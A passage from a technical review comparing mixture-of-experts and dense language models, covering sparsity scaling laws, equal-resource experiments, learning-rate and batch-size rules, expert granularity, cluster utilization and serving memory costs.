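These figures are rough because the formula has serious weaknesses. For a model of 500 million parameters at 10^20 FLOPs, it puts the best sparsity near 77 percent, although the fitted surfaces favour a dense model there. Its third term doesn't depend on model size or data, so it acts as part of the loss floor. With infinite size and data, the formula predicts a loss of 1.40 for a dense model and 1.18 for a routed one at 98 percent sparsity, but the floor should be the same for both. The formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the runs used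 for fitting but only 68 percent in the held-out runs at 98 percent sparsity.

### Equal total parameters

Li, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, directly compared MoE and dense models at total sizes of about 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They first searched for a good routed design and settled on one dense layer followed by MoE layers that each include a shared expert. They then varied the share of active parameters from about 9 to 58 percent, adjusting the number of tokens to keep training compute the same.

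Error was lowest at all three sizes when about 20 percent of the parameters were active. The table shows the error of dense models and of routed models near that share, in bits per character (the average number of bits needed to encode each character of the test text).

| Total size | What is equal besides total parameters | Dense tokens | Routed tokens | Dense error | Routed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
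| 2 billion | Compute | 65 billion | 299 billion | 0.4921 | 0.4857 |
| 2 billion | Tokens | 114 billion | 114 billion | 0.4808 | 0.5013 |
| 7 billion | Compute | 68 billion | 316 billion | 0.4736 | 0.4543 |
| 7 billion | Tokens | 130 billion | 130 billion | 0.4594 | 0.4703 |

At both sizes, the routed model does better when the two models train with equal compute, and the dense model does better when they train on equal numbers of tokens. The routed model's advantage therefore comes from using the compute it saves per token to train on about 4.6 times as many tokens. The 7-billion-parameter routed model trained on 316 billion tokens beat the dense model trained on 130 billion, which used almost twice as much compute. But the 2-billion-parameter routed model did not beat a dense model that used 1.75 times its compute.

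At equal compute, the routed model leads by 4.1 percent at 7 billion parameters and 1.3 percent at 2 billion. The difference may reflect training length more than size. The 7-billion-parameter dense model received only 10 tokens per parameter, half the usual rule of 20, while the smaller one received 30. A routed model can gain more from extra text when the dense model is short of tokens. If training length is the cause, the lead would shrink with longer training at the same size, as the joint law predicts.

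*Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (2026) gives the opposite ranking. It compares a four-layer routed model, which runs 2 of 4 experts per token, with dense models that match either its active or its total parameters. The dense model with the same total of 21 million parameters had a slightly lower loss than the routed model, 1.561 against 1.579.

The two results are compatible. The tiny dense model does about 40 percent more arithmetic per token, so the comparison resembles the equal-token rows in the table, where dense models also win. The tiny routed model also has a high share of active parameters, about 53 percent excluding the vocabulary table. In the 2-billion-parameter experiments of Li and colleagues, a routed model with 51 percent active parameters had a higher error than the dense one even at equal compute (0.4933 against 0.4921).

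### Does the best active share depend on size?

Li and colleagues conclude that the best active share does not depend on model size, which contradicts Abnar and colleagues. They suspect that Abnar and colleagues undertrained their larger models, since they used only 10^20 FLOPs to train models of up to 30 billion parameters. In nearly all their own routed runs, Li and colleagues trained on at least 20 tokens per total parameter.

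The experiments may conflict less than their conclusions do. Li and colleagues tripled the compute when they increased the model size from 2 to 7 billion parameters. Abnar and colleagues found that the best sparsity rises with model size and falls with compute budget, so raising both together should leave it nearly unchanged. Varying size and compute separately would test this explanation.

The two papers also measure sparsity differently. Li and colleagues count active parameters, including attention and the shared expert, while Abnar and colleagues count idle experts. The best 7-billion-parameter model uses 20 percent of its parameters but only 6 of its 78 routed experts, so its sparsity is 92 percent by Abnar and colleagues' definition.

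### Why FLOPs per token are not enough

Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* that comparing routed designs fairly requires reporting arithmetic per token to measure computation, active parameters to measure how many weights a chip must read, and total parameters to measure storage.

Three of their models do almost the same arithmetic per token:

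| FLOPs per token | Total parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.02 billion | 5.28 billion | 2.125 |
| 3.03 billion | 9.90 billion | 2.102 |
| 3.01 billion | 10.02 billion | 2.226 |

The model with 9.90 billion parameters has the lowest loss, 0.023 below that of the first model, but it needs nearly twice the storage. The model with 10.02 billion parameters needs slightly more storage and has by far the highest loss. Wan and colleagues accept that a developer who cares only about compute can pick the model with the lowest loss at a given number of FLOPs per token, but they object that this method ignores how much storage the model needs.

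Active parameters are also an incomplete measure of arithmetic. Attention compares each token with the earlier tokens in its context, and those comparisons use no stored parameters. Wan and colleagues therefore count

FLOPs per token = 6·N_act + 6·T·H·h·L

where T is the context length, H is the number of attention heads, h is the width of a head and L is the number of layers. With a context of 8,192 tokens and 8 heads of width 128, each layer adds about 50 million FLOPs per token. Twenty such layers add a billion, close to a third of the total in their models at 10^20 FLOPs. The usual estimate of 6·N_act·D leaves this out, so two models with the same active parameters but different depths can have quite different training costs.

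Across more than 670 routed models, Wan and colleagues found that the loss hardly changed as the ratio of total to active parameters varied between 18 and 25. All of these models ran 8 of 288 experts per token, and the compute budgets ranged from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. The best models of Li and colleagues have a ratio of only about 5. This difference is to be expected, because Wan and colleagues let total size vary while Li and colleagues fixed it. The large open-weight models of late 2026 have ratios of 20 to 27, which suggests that their makers had plenty of memory. Wan and colleagues trained no dense models for comparison, so their results don't show whether routed or dense models are better.

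### When text is scarce

At equal total parameters, the advantage of routing depends on extra training text, which a developer may not have. Under the joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, when text is limited, the ranking depends on what else is scarce. Suppose a developer has 130 billion tokens and compares a dense model of 6.5 billion parameters with two routed alternatives. The law's predictions for these models extrapolate far beyond its data. The dense model is more than twice the size of the largest dense model in the sweep, and the 32-expert model stores about 28 times as many parameters as any model there.

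| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.5 billion | 6.5 billion | 2.22 |
| 32 experts, same compute as the dense model | 6.5 billion | 139 billion | 2.12 |
| 4 experts, same storage as the dense model | 2.3 billion | 6.5 billion | 2.28 |

If these predictions hold, a developer with limited text and limited compute should choose the 32-expert model, and one with limited text and limited memory should choose the dense model. Li and colleagues' measurements at equal tokens support the second conclusion.

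A developer with limited text and memory but spare compute can also train the routed model on the same text several times. Li and colleagues summarise conflicting earlier findings on repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found almost no harm from up to four passes over the data, while Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that repetition made dense models worse. Xue and colleagues (2023) saw no significant gain from repeated training of routed models when high-quality text was scarce.

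Li and colleagues then gave routed models exactly the same total parameters, compute and distinct text as a dense one. Their 7-billion-parameter dense model read 68 billion tokens once and had an error of 0.4736. The routed models used the same compute to read the same 68 billion tokens several times:

| Active share of parameters | Passes over the text | Error with repeated text | Error with all-new text |
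|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 7.5 | 0.4656 | 0.4624 |
| 16% | 5.7 | 0.4601 | 0.4571 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 0.4590 | 0.4543 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 0.4603 | 0.4588 |

Repeating text reduced the 20 percent model's lead over the dense model by about a quarter, but every routed model in the table still outperformed the dense model. This is the strongest evidence for routing at equal resources. However, the dense model had fewer training tokens than the usual rule recommends, and it did not train on repeated text. The comparison excludes a dense model that also made several passes over the text because it would have needed more compute.

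Training on the same data twice did almost no harm. At the best active share, a model that read 158 billion tokens twice had an error of 0.4549, against 0.4543 for one that read 316 billion different tokens once. At the other shares tested, two passes were slightly better than one. An earlier version of the paper, *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resources?* (Li, Lo and colleagues, 2025), claimed that repetition generally benefits routed models. The conference version is more cautious, noting that two passes did not help at the best share and that further passes always hurt the 7-billion-parameter models.

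Repeating training text can also do damage that doesn't show up in the average error. After fine-tuning, the routed model with 20 percent of its parameters active scored 32.9 percent on the MMLU knowledge test if it had trained on all-new text. If it had trained on repeated text, it scored only 24.6 percent, about the same as the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

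## Tuning and expert size

A compute multiplier is a fair comparison only if both the dense and the routed model are well tuned. A badly tuned dense baseline makes the multiplier too high, and a badly tuned routed model makes it too low. The two settings that matter most are the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is the number of tokens that contribute to one update. Routed models also require a choice of expert size, and three studies disagree about which size is best.

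### Why routed models need different settings

Suppose a batch has a million tokens and the router sends each one to 2 of 64 experts. If the load is balanced, each expert's gradient is averaged over about 31,000 tokens, while the attention layers' gradients are averaged over all million. The expert gradients are therefore noisier, with variance roughly proportional to 1/(A·B), where A is the activation ratio and B is the batch size.

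A larger batch reduces this noise, but for a fixed amount of text it also means fewer updates. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, describe the trade-off as a sum of three penalties:

extra loss = c₁·(B/D)^p + c₂·B^(−q) + c₃·(A·B)^(−q)

D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are positive constants. The first term is the penalty for making fewer updates, the second is the noise in parameters that every token uses, and the third is the noise in the experts. The batch size that minimises the sum grows as the activation ratio falls, but more slowly than 1/A, because only the third term depends on A. Each expert therefore gets fewer tokens per update than a dense layer would, so it needs a lower learning rate. The argument assumes balanced routing and independent tokens, so it predicts the direction of the two effects but not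 their size.

### Rules for the learning rate and batch size

Ludziejewski and colleagues found the earlier literature inconclusive on whether routed models need higher or lower learning rates, so they measured the best rate for models with 1 and 8 experts and fitted a rule:

learning rate = exp(8.39 − 0.81·ln N_act − 0.25·ln E)

Here N_act excludes the vocabulary table, and E is the number of experts. Doubling the active parameters lowers the best rate by 43 percent, and doubling the experts lowers it by 16 percent. For 4 and 32 experts, the rule also picked the best rate or one that did nearly as well. A version refitted without E still looked acceptable for 1 and 8 experts but was clearly wrong for 32.

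In their 2025 work on the compute multiplier, Tian and colleagues tied both settings to the training compute C:

learning rate = 1.1576·C^(−0.1529)

batch size = 0.0694·C^0.3644

They fitted these formulas to models with an activation ratio of 7.8 percent and fitted separate curves for dense models. At large budgets, the routed models trained best with much larger batches and slightly lower learning rates than the dense models. The formulas also worked at activation ratios from 4.7 to 10.9 percent.

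Current models are often much sparser than that, so the same team trained 1,800 more models for the 2026 study. They used six sizes from 10 to 324 million active parameters and activation ratios of 1, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/32, and searched a grid of learning rates and batch sizes for each. Earlier rules disagreed on whether active or total parameters should set the learning rate. Tian and colleagues found that neither is enough, because models matched on either count still had different best settings when their activation ratios differed. Their rules include the ratio directly:

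learning rate = 0.8343·C^(−0.1385)·A^0.1361

batch size = 6.4765·D^0.5181·A^(−0.0841)

At 10^20 FLOPs and 53 billion tokens, these give a dense model a learning rate of 0.0014 and a batch of 2.3 million tokens. They give a model that runs 1 in 32 experts a learning rate of 0.0009 and a batch of 3.1 million tokens, or about 97,000 per expert.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted the learning rate to compute alone, as 3.30·C^(−0.199), and detected no further effect of sparsity. This may not contradict the other results. The rule with the activation ratio predicts that the best learning rate differs by a factor of about 1.6 between the densest and sparsest models in their main sweep, a difference that a coarse grid of learning rates could miss.

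| Study | Learning rate depends on | Rate with 1 in 32 experts active, relative to dense | Batch size, relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | Active parameters, number of experts | 0.42 | Same schedule for all models |
| Tian and colleagues, 2025 | Compute, with separate dense and routed fits | Slightly lower | Much larger |
| Tian and colleagues, 2026 | Compute, activation ratio | 0.62 | 1.34 |
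| Sarkar and colleagues | Compute | 1 | Same size for all models |

The evidence for a sparsity effect is stronger for the learning rate than for the batch size. Tian and colleagues left out one activation ratio at a time and predicted its best settings from the others. A rule based on compute alone typically missed the best learning rate by 28 percent, while a rule that also included the activation ratio missed it by 11 percent. For batch size, the errors were 21 and 17 percent.

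In one check, they doubled the number of active experts in a small model from 2 of 64 to 4 of 64, and both the best batch size and the best learning rate fell. They describe this as the predicted direction, but in their formula the learning rate rises with the activation ratio. The check is weak evidence either way, because the extra compute per token cancels most of that rise and the learning rates on their grid were 40 percent apart.

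### What mistuning costs

Tian and colleagues tested their rule on a model outside the range of the fit, with 324 million active and 12 billion total parameters, an activation ratio of 1/64 and a budget of 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. They compared it with the DeepSeek Law, which bases both settings on compute, and the Step Law, which uses total parameters and tokens. They tested each of these two laws with its published constants and with constants refitted to their own runs.

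The last column of the table shows how much additional compute a routed model would need to offset the extra loss. These estimates assume a loss near 2.5 and use the fits for routed models from Krajewski and colleagues and Ludziejewski and colleagues, which give similar results.

| Rule | Learning rate | Batch size (million tokens) | Extra loss | Compute to make it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with activation ratio | 0.00069 | 5.8 | – | – |
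| Step Law, refitted | 0.00090 | 5.1 | 0.10% | 2% |
| DeepSeek Law, refitted | 0.00081 | 2.7 | 0.14% | 3% |
| DeepSeek Law, published | 0.00086 | 1.5 | 0.72% | 15–17% |
| Step Law, published | 0.00032 | 1.4 | 0.90% | 19–22% |

The two published rules chose batches about a quarter of the size that the new rule recommends, and they led to the largest increases in loss. A learning rate 30 percent too high barely raised the loss when the batch size was nearly right. The small differences in loss are not evidence that the new rule is better, because a 0.1 percent increase is about 0.0025, and Clark and colleagues saw differences of up to 0.01 between runs that differed only in random seed. The two large differences, near 0.02, are probably real. These results come from one model, with one run for each setting.

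Copying a rule from a different training setup can therefore waste about a fifth of a routed model's compute. Errors much larger than those in the table are possible, and some of the studies behind the main scaling laws probably made them.

### Which comparisons were fair

Krajewski and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0002 and batches of half a million tokens for every model, dense or routed. For their largest size, 85 million active parameters, the rule of Ludziejewski and colleagues gives a best rate of 0.0017 for a dense model and 0.0006 for one with 64 experts. By that rule, the dense baseline trained at about an eighth of its best rate and the routed model at about a third. The comparison is rough, because the two groups used different text and batch sizes, and the rule was not tested with as many as 64 experts. But the other formulas based on compute also put the best rate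 for models this small well above 0.0002.

If so, the shared setting hurt the dense models more, which would inflate the multiplier of 20 that Krajewski and colleagues report at 10^20 FLOPs. The 2025 formula of Tian and colleagues gives about 4.5 at that budget. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference partly to tuning and partly to sparsity, because Krajewski's models activated 1 in 64 experts and theirs activated 1 in 32. Sparsity can't explain much of the difference, since the formula gives only about 5.5 at a ratio of 1/64. No one has rerun Krajewski's sweep with tuned learning rates, so the effect of tuning on the multiplier is unknown.

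Tian's 2025 sweep has a milder version of the same problem. It lists one learning rate and one batch size for each model size, whether the model has 2 experts or 256. The fully active model, which stands in for the dense one, therefore trained with settings meant for a routed model. Under the team's later rule, the fully active model's best learning rate is about 40 percent higher than the best rate at an activation ratio of 7.8 percent, and the sparsest model's is about 25 percent lower. Judging by the cost table, errors of this size should change the multiplier by only a few percent. The team's largest comparison, between Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, used separate tuning rules for the two.

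Artetxe and colleagues probably put routed models at a disadvantage by giving them the same settings as dense ones. Ludziejewski and colleagues have the fairest tuning of these studies because they adjust the learning rate to the number of experts.

### Three definitions of granularity

Krajewski and colleagues found that loss keeps falling as experts get smaller. Tian and colleagues found that loss follows a U-shape, with its minimum at a granularity of about 12. In Sarkar and colleagues' runs, loss fell as granularity rose to 4, then flattened or rose slightly at 8.

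Krajewski, Tian and Sarkar define granularity differently. Each divides a reference width by w, the inner width of one expert, but the reference is 4d for Krajewski, 2d for Tian and 2.5d for Sarkar, where d is the length of the model's vectors. A granularity of 12 in Tian's units means experts of width d/6, which is a granularity of 24 in Krajewski's.

Experts can also be compared by parameter count. Krajewski's experts have two matrices, while those in the other two studies have a third for their gated activation, which gives them 50 percent more parameters at the same width. By parameter count, Tian's best expert is one sixteenth the size of a standard dense layer, so its granularity in Krajewski's units is 16.

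| Study | Definition | Range tested | Range in Krajewski's units, by width | Range in Krajewski's units, by parameters | Lowest loss, by width | Lowest loss, by parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 4d/w | 1–16 | 1–16 | 1–16 | 16, the finest fitted | 16, the finest fitted |
| Tian and colleagues, 2025 | 2d/w | 2–16 | 4–32 | 2.7–21 | 24 | 16 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 2.5d/w | 1–8 | 1.6–12.8 | 1.1–8.5 | 6.4–12.8 | 4.3–8.5 |

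The conversion removes most of the conflict between Krajewski and Tian. Krajewski's data stop at 16, at or just short of Tian's best point, so they could not have shown the loss rising beyond it. The two laws also agree reasonably well where the data overlap. Between 4 and 16 in Krajewski's units, converted by width, the multiplier rises by about 36 percent under Tian's formula. Under Krajewski's law, it rises by about 27 percent for a model with a billion active parameters.

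### Where the experts become too small

Under Krajewski's law, the best granularity for large training runs is 32 or 64, but none of the runs used to fit the law had a granularity that high. Its granularity term, g/G^γ, can only fall as G rises, so the formula cannot describe a loss that falls and then rises with G. Krajewski and colleagues also refitted the law on random subsets of their runs and got narrow ranges for the best granularity, such as 32 to 64 for a model with 70 billion active parameters. This resampling shows how much the fitted constants vary, but it can't detect such a rise in loss because every refit uses the same formula.

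They did see loss get worse in one extreme case, a small model with vectors of 256 numbers and a granularity of 64. Each layer had 4,096 experts, each with an inner width of only 16. The router had about a million parameters, more than the 786,000 active parameters in the rest of the block. They suspect that better initialisation of the experts or a different routing algorithm could help.

Tian's U-shape is shallow. At an activation ratio of 3.1 percent, the fitted formula gives these multipliers relative to the best one:

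| Granularity, Tian's units | By width in Krajewski's units | Multiplier relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 24 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.99 |

Making experts as wide as the model's vectors loses about a quarter of the possible saving, while any granularity between 8 and 16 loses only about 1 percent. For a comparison with dense models, splitting the experts at all matters much more than finding the exact optimum.

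Tian and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Krajewski to the different definitions, the shared learning rate and the different activation ratio. The difference in definitions is a convincing explanation. The activation ratio affects the size of the multiplier, but there is no obvious reason why it should turn a falling curve into a U-shape. The shared learning rate is also a doubtful explanation. In the 2026 study, Tian and colleagues compared 2 of 64 experts with 4 of 128 experts half as wide, and the best learning rate and batch size were about the same for both. However, they made this comparison on only one small model, trained on 4.6 billion tokens.

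Load balancing is a further cause, and Tian's data support this. When the 2025 granularity sweep was repeated with the load-balancing penalty cut to a tenth of its usual strength, the best granularity dropped from about 12 to between 6 and 8 (12 to 16 in Krajewski's width-based units). Tian's team reason that a weak router can't spread tokens well over many small experts, so fewer and larger ones do better. Krajewski's routing method balances the load by design, so it may tolerate smaller experts than Tian's. Testing that would require well-balanced runs at granularities of 24 and above, in models large enough that the router uses only a small share of the compute.

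Sarkar's result is harder to reconcile because the gains flatten at larger experts than in Tian's study. The flattening is also less certain. Sarkar and colleagues say the rise at 8 is within the noise between runs. For a model with 10 billion total parameters, 5 percent of them active, their fitted law predicts that moving from 4 to 8 lowers the loss by only about 0.010, close to the law's typical error of 0.008 on held-out runs. Their data are therefore compatible with small further gains, no gain or slightly worse performance.

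Sarkar's team gave every layer one shared expert of the same width as a routed one, so the shared expert shrank along with the routed ones. This could account for some of the flattening they found. Tian's team kept the total shared width constant by increasing the number of shared experts from 1 to 8 as the experts shrank.

### Other settings in a routed model

Tian and colleagues also tested three design choices in 2025, holding the compute per token fixed:

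| Choice | What they varied | Best value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared experts | 0 to 83 percent of the 12 active experts | 17 percent up to 10^20 FLOPs, 8 percent above | U-shaped loss; having none is usually worse |
| Dense layers at the start | The first 0 to 3 of 60 layers | None at 10^18 FLOPs, 2 or 3 at 3 × 10^20 | Very small |
| Attention's share of compute | About 20 to 50 percent | 30 to 40 percent | Very small |

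They conclude that a large model should have one shared expert. Making the first few layers dense barely changes the loss, but it saves parameters and avoids unbalanced routing in those layers.

The attention result helps in comparing studies, because two groups can divide compute between attention and experts quite differently without much effect on their multipliers. The split does affect memory. Attention does more arithmetic per parameter than the experts, so a model that uses a larger share of its compute for attention has fewer total parameters for the same compute per token.

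Most of these choices have wide, flat optima, so a routed baseline is less sensitive to tuning than its number of settings suggests. The batch size and the learning rate are exceptions. Tian's team varied one choice at a time, which assumes that the effects are independent. That assumption fails for at least one pair, since weaker load balancing changed the best expert size.

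## FLOPs, memory traffic and training time

Developers pay for chips by the hour, and chips spend part of each hour waiting for data. If routed models make chips wait longer than dense models do, equal FLOPs do not mean equal cost. The saving in chip time is

time multiplier = compute multiplier × (FLOPs utilization of the routed model / FLOPs utilization of the dense model)

FLOPs utilization is the share of a cluster's peak arithmetic speed that a training run uses for the model's own computation. A routed model with a compute multiplier of 7 and 60 percent of the dense model's utilization would cut chip time by a factor of about 4.

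### What a FLOP count leaves out

The experts of a large routed layer rarely fit on one chip, so developers spread them over several. Each token's vector travels to the chip that holds its expert, and the result travels back. Sarkar and colleagues found that utilization rose as they spread the experts over up to 8 chips, all in one machine, but fell at 16 because tokens then had to cross the slower network between machines.

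Routing also splits the computation into smaller matrix multiplications. A chip that processes four sequences of 2,048 tokens can send all 8,192 tokens through a dense layer in one matrix multiplication. If the router picks 2 of 128 experts per token, each expert gets about 128 tokens. Chips reach a much smaller share of their peak speed on such small multiplications, and treating the experts' work as one dense multiplication can overstate utilization up to tenfold.

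Uneven load across experts adds waiting time, because a training step can't finish until the chip with the busiest expert does. Experts take up memory even when idle, which forces developers to split the model over more chips or to discard intermediate results and recompute them later. Recomputation keeps the chips busy, but it doesn't count towards utilization because the model doesn't require it.

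The A100 timings by Krajewski and colleagues were an early sign of such overhead, because routing cancelled the advantage of granularity 16 over 8. A FLOP count that includes the router nearly predicts this result. For the model they timed, with 7 million active parameters, their scaling law predicts that moving from granularity 8 to 16 lowers the loss by about 0.021, the same reduction as using the extra computation to train on more tokens at granularity 8. Their count omits transfers between chips, and they warn that finer experts can increase that overhead too.

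### Predicting how much compute a cluster delivers

Sarkar's team, at Amazon, built a method called MOSAIC that chooses a routed model for a particular cluster and training period. They define utilization as

utilization = 6 · N_act · (tokens per step) / (seconds per step · number of chips · peak FLOPs per second of one chip)

N_act is the number of active parameters. The "deliverable" FLOPs are the cluster's peak FLOPs over the whole training period, multiplied by the utilization and by the share of time the cluster spends training. Unlike an ordinary compute budget, this number depends on the model.

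To predict utilization, they timed the main operations on Nvidia B200 chips: matrix multiplications of many shapes, attention, routing and exchanges between chips. Their performance model adds up these times for one training step and includes the idle time when chips handle different layers in sequence. One fitted correction accounts for delays and overlaps that the isolated timings miss. The program then tries the possible ways of dividing a model among the chips and returns the fastest one that fits in memory.

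They checked the predictions against real training steps:

| Active parameters | Total parameters | Chips | Average error in utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 16 billion | 32 | 9.6% |
| 5.4 billion | 127 billion | 256 and 512 | 9.0% |
| 18 billion | 434 billion | 512 | 13.2% |

For the largest model, the best layout had 3.1 times the utilization of the worst, although the FLOPs per token were the same.

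### The four-variable law

To predict loss, Sarkar and colleagues trained about 150 routed models with 0.2 to 79 billion total parameters, of which 0.1 to 2.7 billion were active. The runs used 3 to 56 billion tokens and at most 8.1 × 10^20 FLOPs. Their sparsity S is the share of all parameters that a token does not use, so it counts attention as well as experts. With the fitted constants, the law is

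L = 8.46/N^0.105 + 88.3/D^0.207 + 0.183/(1 − S)^0.125 + 0.712/((1 − S)^0.557 · N^0.170 · G^0.951) + 0.313

N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and G is the granularity in the paper's units. The data do not determine all of these constants individually. The third and fourth terms are penalties for sparsity, and finer experts reduce the fourth. Sparsity still helps for a fixed number of active parameters because it increases N, which lowers the first term by more than the penalties rise.

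The effect shows up when the compute budget is fixed and the model size is free. For a budget of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOPs and a granularity of 4, the published constants give these losses at the best model size:

| Sparsity | Total parameters divided by active | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.65 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 1.62 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 1.60 |

The loss keeps falling as sparsity rises to 0.981, the highest value tested. A developer who counts only model FLOPs would therefore choose the sparsest model available. Sarkar's team do not expect the loss to keep falling all the way to a sparsity of 1, where the penalty terms dominate.

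However, the gains are small enough that a modest drop in utilization can cancel them. At this budget, 10 percent more compute lowers the loss by about 0.007. Raising sparsity from 0.96 to 0.985 lowers it by about 0.02, so the sparser model is worth choosing only if the cluster runs it at more than about three quarters of the other model's utilization.

### Four machines for five days

Their main example uses four machines with eight B200 chips each for five days. One chip can do 2.25 × 10^15 FLOPs per second, so the cluster's ceiling is

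32 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 432,000 seconds = 3.1 × 10^22 FLOPs

The prescription based on FLOPs alone is to train at a sparsity of 0.985 with 3.3 × 10^21 model FLOPs. The cluster would need a utilization of at least 10.6 percent to finish this run in time, but according to the performance model, no design with a sparsity above 0.96 reaches that.

Sarkar's team then gave each sparsity only as many tokens as the cluster could process in the five days. With this limit, the predicted loss falls and then rises as sparsity increases, and its minimum lies within the range of the data. The minimum is 0.031 below the loss at a sparsity of 0.985. Under the scaling law, an equal reduction in loss would otherwise take about 55 percent more compute. The difference is about four times the law's typical error on held-out runs, but the law is being extrapolated to a budget about four times that of the largest run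 in the fit.

The optimum appears because time per FLOP rises with sparsity. On 512 chips, the sparsest design in one comparison took 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse. A second comparison fixed sparsity and varied granularity. There, the design with the lowest loss for its FLOPs took 2.66 times as long per FLOP as the fastest.

### Larger clusters

With 32 machines for 20 days, the search chose a model with 14.5 billion active and about 330 billion total parameters. The model has a granularity of 4, runs 2 of 96 experts per token and has a predicted utilization of 12.4 percent. Another design, with fewer and larger experts, could perform 1.94 × 10^23 model FLOPs in the same period, compared with 1.23 × 10^23 for the chosen model, but its predicted loss was higher. The best model therefore has neither the lowest loss per FLOP nor the highest utilization.

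The predicted best sparsity stayed between about 0.915 and 0.963, with no clear trend, as the training period varied from 10 to 40 days and the cluster from 16 to 128 machines. At these sparsities, a model has about 12 to 27 times as many total parameters as active ones. The large open-weight models of late 2026 fall inside that range, but this only weakly supports the predictions, since the models' makers use other training software and also consider serving costs. The predictions also extrapolate far beyond the fitted data, since the 20-day run would use about 150 times as many FLOPs as the largest run in the fit.

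None of these searches included a dense model. The sweep had no runs below a sparsity of about 0.5, and the searches on larger clusters excluded designs below 0.7. The results show how clusters limit sparsity among routed models, but not how their training time compares with a dense model's.

### Four real training runs

To test the method, Sarkar and colleagues picked four designs for eight machines and trained each on more than 200 billion tokens. The last two columns give utilization relative to the highest of the four.

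| Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity | Granularity | Predicted utilization (relative) | Measured utilization (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 billion | 8.5 billion | 0.966 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 126 billion | 5.6 billion | 0.956 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 66 billion | 8.5 billion | 0.872 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 66 billion | 7.3 billion | 0.889 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The performance model ranked the four designs correctly but overstated the penalty for the two sparsest. The 250-billion-parameter model ran at 84 percent of the best utilization instead of the predicted 60 percent. At the budget of the four-machine example, an error of that size corresponds to about 0.024 in loss, most of the 0.031 gain. If the same error affects that example, the true optimum would be sparser than predicted, and the gain from avoiding the edge of the data would be much smaller.

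The ranking of the top two models depends on whether they are compared by model FLOPs or by hardware time. By model FLOPs, the 126-billion-parameter model led the 250-billion one for most of the range up to about 10^22 FLOPs. The curves then met, and the larger model moved ahead by less than the width of the smoothed curves. When Sarkar's team divided each run's FLOPs by its measured utilization, the larger model took the lead much earlier, because it did about 1.2 times as much computation in the same hardware time.

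Comparing models by FLOPs does give a different result from comparing them by training time, but the difference has more to do with expert size than with sparsity. The model that looked better per FLOP had smaller experts and was slightly less sparse. The runs support the claim that small experts add training time that FLOP counts don't include. They don't test whether an intermediate sparsity is best, because the sparsest of the four models also had the lowest predicted loss.

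### Batch size and memory bandwidth in serving

Training processes thousands of tokens at once, but a model answering users generates one token per request at each step. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory at every step, however many requests it handles, so serving more requests together spreads each read over more tokens. According to *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026), computation time per step stays about the same across small batches because memory reads dominate, while communication time grows with the batch. Memory also limits the batch size, since each request needs its own cache.

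Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates the batch size at which reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic:

critical batch = (bytes per parameter × peak FLOPs per second) / (2 × memory bandwidth)

On a chip with 4.5 × 10^15 FLOPs per second and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, a dense model stored at one byte per parameter spends as long on arithmetic as on reading its weights when it processes about 280 tokens at a time. With fewer tokens, memory traffic limits the dense model's speed, and a routed model's lower arithmetic doesn't help by itself.

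A routed model reads only the experts that some token in the batch needs. If every expert is equally likely to be chosen and a share s of them runs per token, Erdil expects a batch of b tokens to use a share

1 − (1 − s)^b

of the experts. DeepSeek-V3, a routed model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, runs 8 of 256 routed experts per token. The table compares its expert layers with those of a dense model that has five times as many feed-forward parameters as the routed model activates. The last two columns give the weights read per token as a percentage of all the routed model's expert weights.

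| Tokens in the batch | Share of experts read | Routed model, per token | Dense model, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 15.6% |
| 8 | 22% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| 32 | 64% | 2.0% | 0.49% |
| 128 | 98% | 0.77% | 0.12% |

With a single request, the routed model reads a fifth as much from memory as the dense one. With more than about five tokens per batch, it reads more. Its advantage in arithmetic can return only at very large batches, because each expert would need about 280 tokens per step, or roughly 9,000 for the whole layer.

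### The qs inequality

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), researchers at the chip maker AMD, turn this comparison into a rule in *The qs Inequality*. Let q be the factor by which a dense model must exceed the routed model's active parameters to match its quality, and s the fraction of experts each token uses. Once a batch is large enough to use every expert, the routed model reads 1/(qs) times as many feed-forward weights per token as the dense one. For DeepSeek-V3 with q = 5, that ratio is 6.4. The routed model therefore reads more whenever qs is below 1, meaning that the matching dense model is smaller than the full set of experts. This is nearly always so, because routed models seldom match dense ones of the same total size.

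They then calculated serving speed on 64 chips, choosing the best layout for each model:

| Context length (tokens) | Batch, routed model | Batch, dense model | Speed of dense model relative to routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31,349 | 34,263 | 2.1 |
| 16,000 | 1,959 | 2,141 | 5.3 |
| 128,000 | 244 | 267 | 4.5 |
| 4 million | 7 | 8 | 1.3 |

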